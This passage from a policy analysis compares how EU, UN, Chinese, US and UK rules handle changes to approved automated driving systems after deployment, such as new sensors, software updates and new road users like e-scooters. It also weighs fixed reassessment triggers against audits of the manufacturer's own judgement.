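The Commission introduced these requirements before allowing such cars in unlimited numbers. Under the earlier scheme, manufacturers could register no more than 1,500 vehicles of a type in the EU each year. With larger numbers, one wrong assumption about car parks would affect many more vehicles.

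The amendment also requires manufacturers of all driverless vehicles to make safety-management arrangements with the organisations that deploy them, as they already had to with suppliers. This could help the shuttle's manufacturer, because the operator's staff will probably be the first to notice e-scooters on the route. The arrangements must cover communication and internal audits but need not cover the collection of in-service data, so the manufacturer would benefit from adding that to its contract with the operator.

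### The UN rules and their legal effect

The global rules of June 2026 exist in two versions. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that regulations under this treaty bind the countries that apply them, and that participating countries recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 treaty whose members include the United States, China and Canada. It is a non-binding template, and each country decides whether and how to turn it into national law.

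Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force, despite the vote in June. The United Nations (2026) notified the members of the 1958 treaty on 30 July. The regulation will count as adopted, and enter into force, unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It can therefore enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. A country can agree to the regulation but choose not to apply it from that date.

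Both versions require a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring after deployment. A co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on these three than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs. An approval authority or a designated assessor reviews the manufacturer's safety case. The draft template also required manufacturers to report "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

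This approach can in principle handle both e-scooters and new lidars, because either can make a claim in the safety case false. But the outcome depends on how well the manufacturer traces the change and how closely the reviewer reads the result.

UN vehicle regulations normally require a manufacturer to notify the authority when it modifies an approved type, and the authority then decides whether more tests are needed. This process is harder to apply to software that changes every few weeks. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists "system updates and thresholds" among the topics for a second phase of work, along with systems in which a single AI model performs the whole driving task. The group responsible for this work has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts.

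The group is also considering whether authorities could approve a driving system separately from the vehicle, as they do with tyres and lamps. A British paper on the idea says one benefit would be avoiding repeated assessments for different vehicles, and one problem would be unclear legal responsibility. The camera tests are another reason for caution, because detectors did worse with another vehicle's camera positions. It therefore seems essential to validate the system in each vehicle, as the paper suggests.

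Guidance on interpreting both versions, including the safety case and reporting after deployment, is nearly finished. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the possible adoption date, so Regulation No. 185 may enter into force about two months before the guidance is final.

### China, the United States and the United Kingdom

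China published its own mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. In January, China's representative told the UN working party that the national rules build on the draft global template and add more detailed provisions. Because the 2028 date covers existing types, the new standard may require a manufacturer to reassess a vehicle that has not changed.

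In May 2026, the United States had no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving systems, and manufacturers there certify their own vehicles. After launch, a company must notify NHTSA of a safety defect. A change alone does not create this duty, so a company can replace every sensor in its fleet without federal approval of the new safety case.

This could change. In its *Notice and Request for Comment*, NHTSA sought views on the draft global template, including how the US position might relate to future domestic action. It is also updating its voluntary guidance, which could include chapters on safety cases, roadworks, and maintenance and monitoring after deployment. Comments are open until July 2027. States can already be stricter. California, for example, demanded evidence about construction zones before allowing Waymo back on freeways.

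Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company takes responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives. While the vehicle is in use, the government can demand information from the company and vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation, whether or not anyone has modified the vehicle. Officials could therefore act when a change to a street makes the vehicle unsafe, although the Act leaves much of the detail to secondary legislation.

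| | EU | UN rules | US federal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a change | New sensors or sensor positions, software that alters a function, wear, new traffic scenarios | In principle, anything that undermines the safety case; thresholds for updates are under discussion | No definition specific to automated driving |
| Who decides whether it is significant | The authority for sensors; the manufacturer, under audit, for wear and traffic | The manufacturer, with review by an authority or assessor | The manufacturer, unless NHTSA finds a defect |
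| What needs a new assessment | Changed sensors; otherwise whatever the manufacturer's processes or the authority identify | The affected safety case, with no fixed list of tests | Nothing fixed in advance |
| What the company reports | Critical occurrences at once, some others within a month, a longer list yearly | Critical and significant occurrences | Safety defects and certain crashes |

### A duty to analyse without a method

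EU law gives manufacturers much more guidance on finding hazards than on tracing the effects of changes. It suggests three specific techniques for finding hazards, including fault trees, and requires sensitivity analysis for simulations. For changes after launch, it requires only "processes". An auditor can check that a manufacturer has these, but has no benchmark for judging whether they find the affected evidence.

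Industry standards leave a similar gap. ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics, requires an impact analysis when a company modifies a system or uses it in a modified environment, and a documented decision on each change request. But engineers must still work out which test results the change affects. The standard also addresses malfunctions, and the arrival of e-scooters does not make any part of the shuttle malfunction.

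UL 4600 is more useful for that problem because it requires indicators tied to claims, and a breach of an indicator can start an analysis even when nobody has changed the vehicle. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI components, including during operation, and ISO/TS 5083:2025 covers the design and validation of whole automated driving systems. Neither provides a ready-made rule for sorting the shuttle's eight items into "keep", "check" and "repeat". York's SACE guidance does not cover safety work during operation.

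The published methods are immature and laws are slow to change, which is a good reason not to write one method into law. Whatever method the manufacturer uses, a regulator could require it to submit, after each significant change, a list of the evidence it kept, checked and repeated, with a reason for every item it kept. A reviewer could then question individual decisions, which is hard to do with a general description of a process.

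### Fixed triggers or the manufacturer's judgement

Regulators disagree about how often a changed vehicle should go back to the authority. In the EU, any change to a sensor leads to a new assessment. For AI, the Netherlands has proposed a different approach, which GlobalAutoRegs describes as a management system covering data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring. Authorities would regulate the manufacturer's processes and would not need to approve every updated model again.

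The argument for the Dutch approach is strongest for software that changes often. If an authority needs six weeks for each approval and handles one version at a time, a manufacturer that retrains its detector every month would produce 12 versions a year but get approval for eight or nine at most. It would probably combine several changes in one version, making the effect of each harder to trace. Safety fixes would also have to wait. Waymo installed its June remedy on its driverless vehicles in about two weeks, although a restriction on freeway driving could have protected road workers during a longer wait.

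Fixed triggers also treat very different changes alike. The EU rule would require a new assessment even after the lidar swaps that barely affected detection in the cross-sensor tests. It might not require one after a software update that changes how a vehicle ranks hazards, though that update could matter more than such a swap.

The main argument for fixed triggers is that a manufacturer saves time and money whenever it decides that a change is minor. Its engineers may also make honest mistakes, since few people would have expected a lidar with four times as many beams to make detection worse. An audit is a weak safeguard against such mistakes. If a manufacturer decides 500 times a year that a change does not affect safety, and is wrong ten times, an auditor who examines 20 of these decisions at random has only about a one in three chance of seeing a wrong one, and must then recognise the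 mistake.

A short list of fixed triggers seems justified for changes whose effects engineers predict badly or for which no evidence exists yet. New sensors, new sensor positions and extensions of the ODD belong on it. For frequent software updates, a better safeguard would be for the authority to choose some of the regression tests and have the manufacturer run them on new recordings. This takes less time than a full approval, and the manufacturer cannot prepare for tests it does not know in advance.

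### Changes without a date or an author

Both approaches work best when the manufacturer makes the change. A new lidar has a work order, a date and a person who approved it, so a law can require that person to report the change. Such a requirement is harder to apply to the gradual spread of e-scooters, which has no specific date and needs no one's approval at the manufacturer.

Under EU law, a manufacturer must report a newly identified traffic scenario within a month if it has modified the vehicle to remove an unreasonable risk. The deadline therefore depends on the manufacturer's response rather than on when the scenario first arises. If scooters appear on the roads, for example, a manufacturer that has not noticed them has nothing to report.

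The duty to report driving outside the ODD does not help identify this change either. The EU's list of ODD conditions that a vehicle must recognise includes rain, fog, light, time of day and road markings, but not types of road user, so a shuttle surrounded by e-scooters on a sunny day can still be inside its ODD. WMG's proposal to include types of moving road user in the UN guidance would make the change easier to recognise, provided that someone compares the listed types with the road users on the street.

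Regular reviews can supply the missing date. In the earlier example, if the riders' share doubles each year, the detector exceeds its permitted miss rate after about 16 months. At an annual review, after 12 months, the share would be 4%, and there would still be time to act. If the first review took place when the three-year certificate expired, it would come about 20 months too late.

Some changes in the surroundings are decided by a single body that vehicle law does not usually address, such as a town that opens a school or moves a crossing. The EU leaves member states free to regulate the operational safety of local transport services, so a national rule or a contract could require the town to tell the shuttle's operator beforehand, much as the parking amendment requires an assessment of planned changes. Nobody can give such notice when thousands of people separately decide to buy scooters.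 For changes like this, a rule would have to specify who counts the riders, how often, and at what share the company must restrict the service or produce new evidence.
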